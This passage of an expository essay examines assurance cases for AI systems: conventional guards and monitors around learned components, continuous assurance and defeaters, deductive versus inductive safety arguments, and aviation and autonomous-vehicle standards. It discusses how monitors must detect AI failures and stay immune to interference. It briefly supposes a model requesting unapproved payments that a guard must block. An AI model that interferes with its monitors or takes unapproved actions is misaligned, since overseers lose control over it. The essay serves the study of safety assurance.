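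So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use at design time. It regenerates sections of the argument when the properties or results from one of their two verification tools change. Engineers still link the results from the other tool by hand. The parts for operation and later modification remain a proposal.

Such a structure would suit guarded AI components, because retraining the network affects only some of the subclaims. The braking calculation, the proof of the monitor and the tests of the fallback remain valid for the new version. The estimate of how often the guard must act must be re-examined, along with any claim that the network can't interfere with the guard.

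The main weakness of continuous assurance is that somebody has to choose the triggers for reopening the assurance case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) studies defeaters, which are conditions or gaps that undermine a claim in an assurance case. Unexpected turbulence higher up, for instance, would defeat the claim that a small unmanned aircraft can fly safely in the current wind. The paper points out that existing frameworks for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes of context. A monitor for wind speed at the aircraft would not reopen the case when a new housing estate is built under the flight path.

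Gohar and colleagues suggest a standard record for each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things each record should include, such as who found the defeater, what risk remains after mitigation, and which events should lead to a new review. They tried the records on two systems and left broader tests with users to future work. Better records should help reviewers question old assumptions, but a person still has to notice when a change in circumstances makes an assumption false.

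### Can the case be a proof?

If experience can reopen any claim, it may seem odd to present an assurance case as a deductive proof. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, whereas in an inductive argument, true premises only make the conclusion likely.

Some safety engineers follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who rejected formal logic as a model for everyday arguments. In his model, an argument includes qualifiers, such as "presumably", and lists the circumstances that would defeat it. Rushby thinks this suits ethics or aesthetics better than certification. Reasonable people may never agree about a painting, but doubts about an aircraft usually concern facts that nobody knows yet. He would write each doubt as an explicit assumption and keep the reasoning deductive. Software can then check the reasoning, which it couldn't do if the steps relied on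 words like "presumably", and engineers can monitor some of the assumptions while the system runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby also require a case to be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no credible new information would overturn it. Safety performance indicators seem to conflict with this. Johansson and Koopman define them as thresholds on the validity of claims, which presupposes that operation may show a claim to be invalid. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that indefeasibility applies to the critical claims at the top, while indicators measure lesser ones. If a problem with a lesser claim spreads to a critical one, the case was deficient, but indefeasibility was still the right standard.

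Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, that deduction alone is not enough in safety cases for generative AI and software agents. Classical safety cases assume a precise specification, identifiable hazards and a design that stays fixed after approval. Developers of these AI systems discover many capabilities only after training and often have no agreed right answer to test against. They may have to argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety cases for these systems must include statistical and inductive reasoning and need continual updates.

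Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether a particular case is deficient. In an open environment, the premise that the hazard analysis has found everything important will always be uncertain. Writing the argument as a deduction shows where this uncertainty lies, though it doesn't remove it. If the geofenced aircraft escapes, at least one of the written premises must be false, so investigators have a short list to check.

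That advantage shrinks when nearly all the doubt is about one premise. A developer could base a deductive case for a chatbot on the premise that its tests represent every harmful use. The logic would be valid, but a reviewer would learn little from it because the whole dispute would be about that premise.

### What current rules accept

Existing standards give conditional credit for guards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, a guideline for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM, as endorsing conventional guards around AI components. Fenn and colleagues cite a 2021 ASTM standard for the same kind of design.

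In civil aviation, the option of building an AI function only to level C behind a level A guard comes with conditions. Fenn and colleagues list what current practice requires:

- The AI function must still reach at least level C. Designers may take this reduction only once, so they can't claim it for a component if they have already used it for the larger system.
- The guard must correctly detect all failure conditions of the AI function under all operating conditions.
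- No failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think that designers could meet the last of these requirements by isolating the monitor, but that it is unclear whether anyone can meet the other two for AI. No broadly accepted method exists for finding a learned component's failure rate or for showing what level of assurance it has reached. Detecting all failures under all conditions requires complete coverage. A distance check can provide this for a geofence, but engineers don't know how to demonstrate that a check on camera images does.

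In 2023, Fenn and colleagues reported that new guidance for AI in aviation was still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was preparing some of it, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were working on the rest. The drafts proposed objectives mainly for the development process and gave less help with choosing an architecture.

The UL 4600 standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars puts more weight on experience in use than the aviation rules do, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that it has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. The approaches complement each other because the aviation rules concern how well engineers build the guard, while the indicators help show whether the claims about it were right.

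Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to use safety cases too, but many of these have a different structure. Lee and colleagues describe a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Tests before release provide most of the evidence in such a case, and no guard is necessary as long as the model lacks the ability. If a later version gains it, the argument fails, and the developer has to rely on safeguards, which may include checks in operation.

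Lee and colleagues propose a system in which developers build the cases, government bodies or accredited third parties validate them, and a registry keeps approved versions for later audits. They applied their templates to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This shows that such a case can be written, but not that systems with one are safer.

A company that builds a product on another developer's model does not control updates to that model, so the system in use may no longer be the one that was assessed. An assurance case that rests on tests of the old model then loses much of its support. If a conventional guard blocks every payment without a recorded approval, the argument for that rule still holds after the update, but the company has to measure again how often the new model requests unapproved payments.
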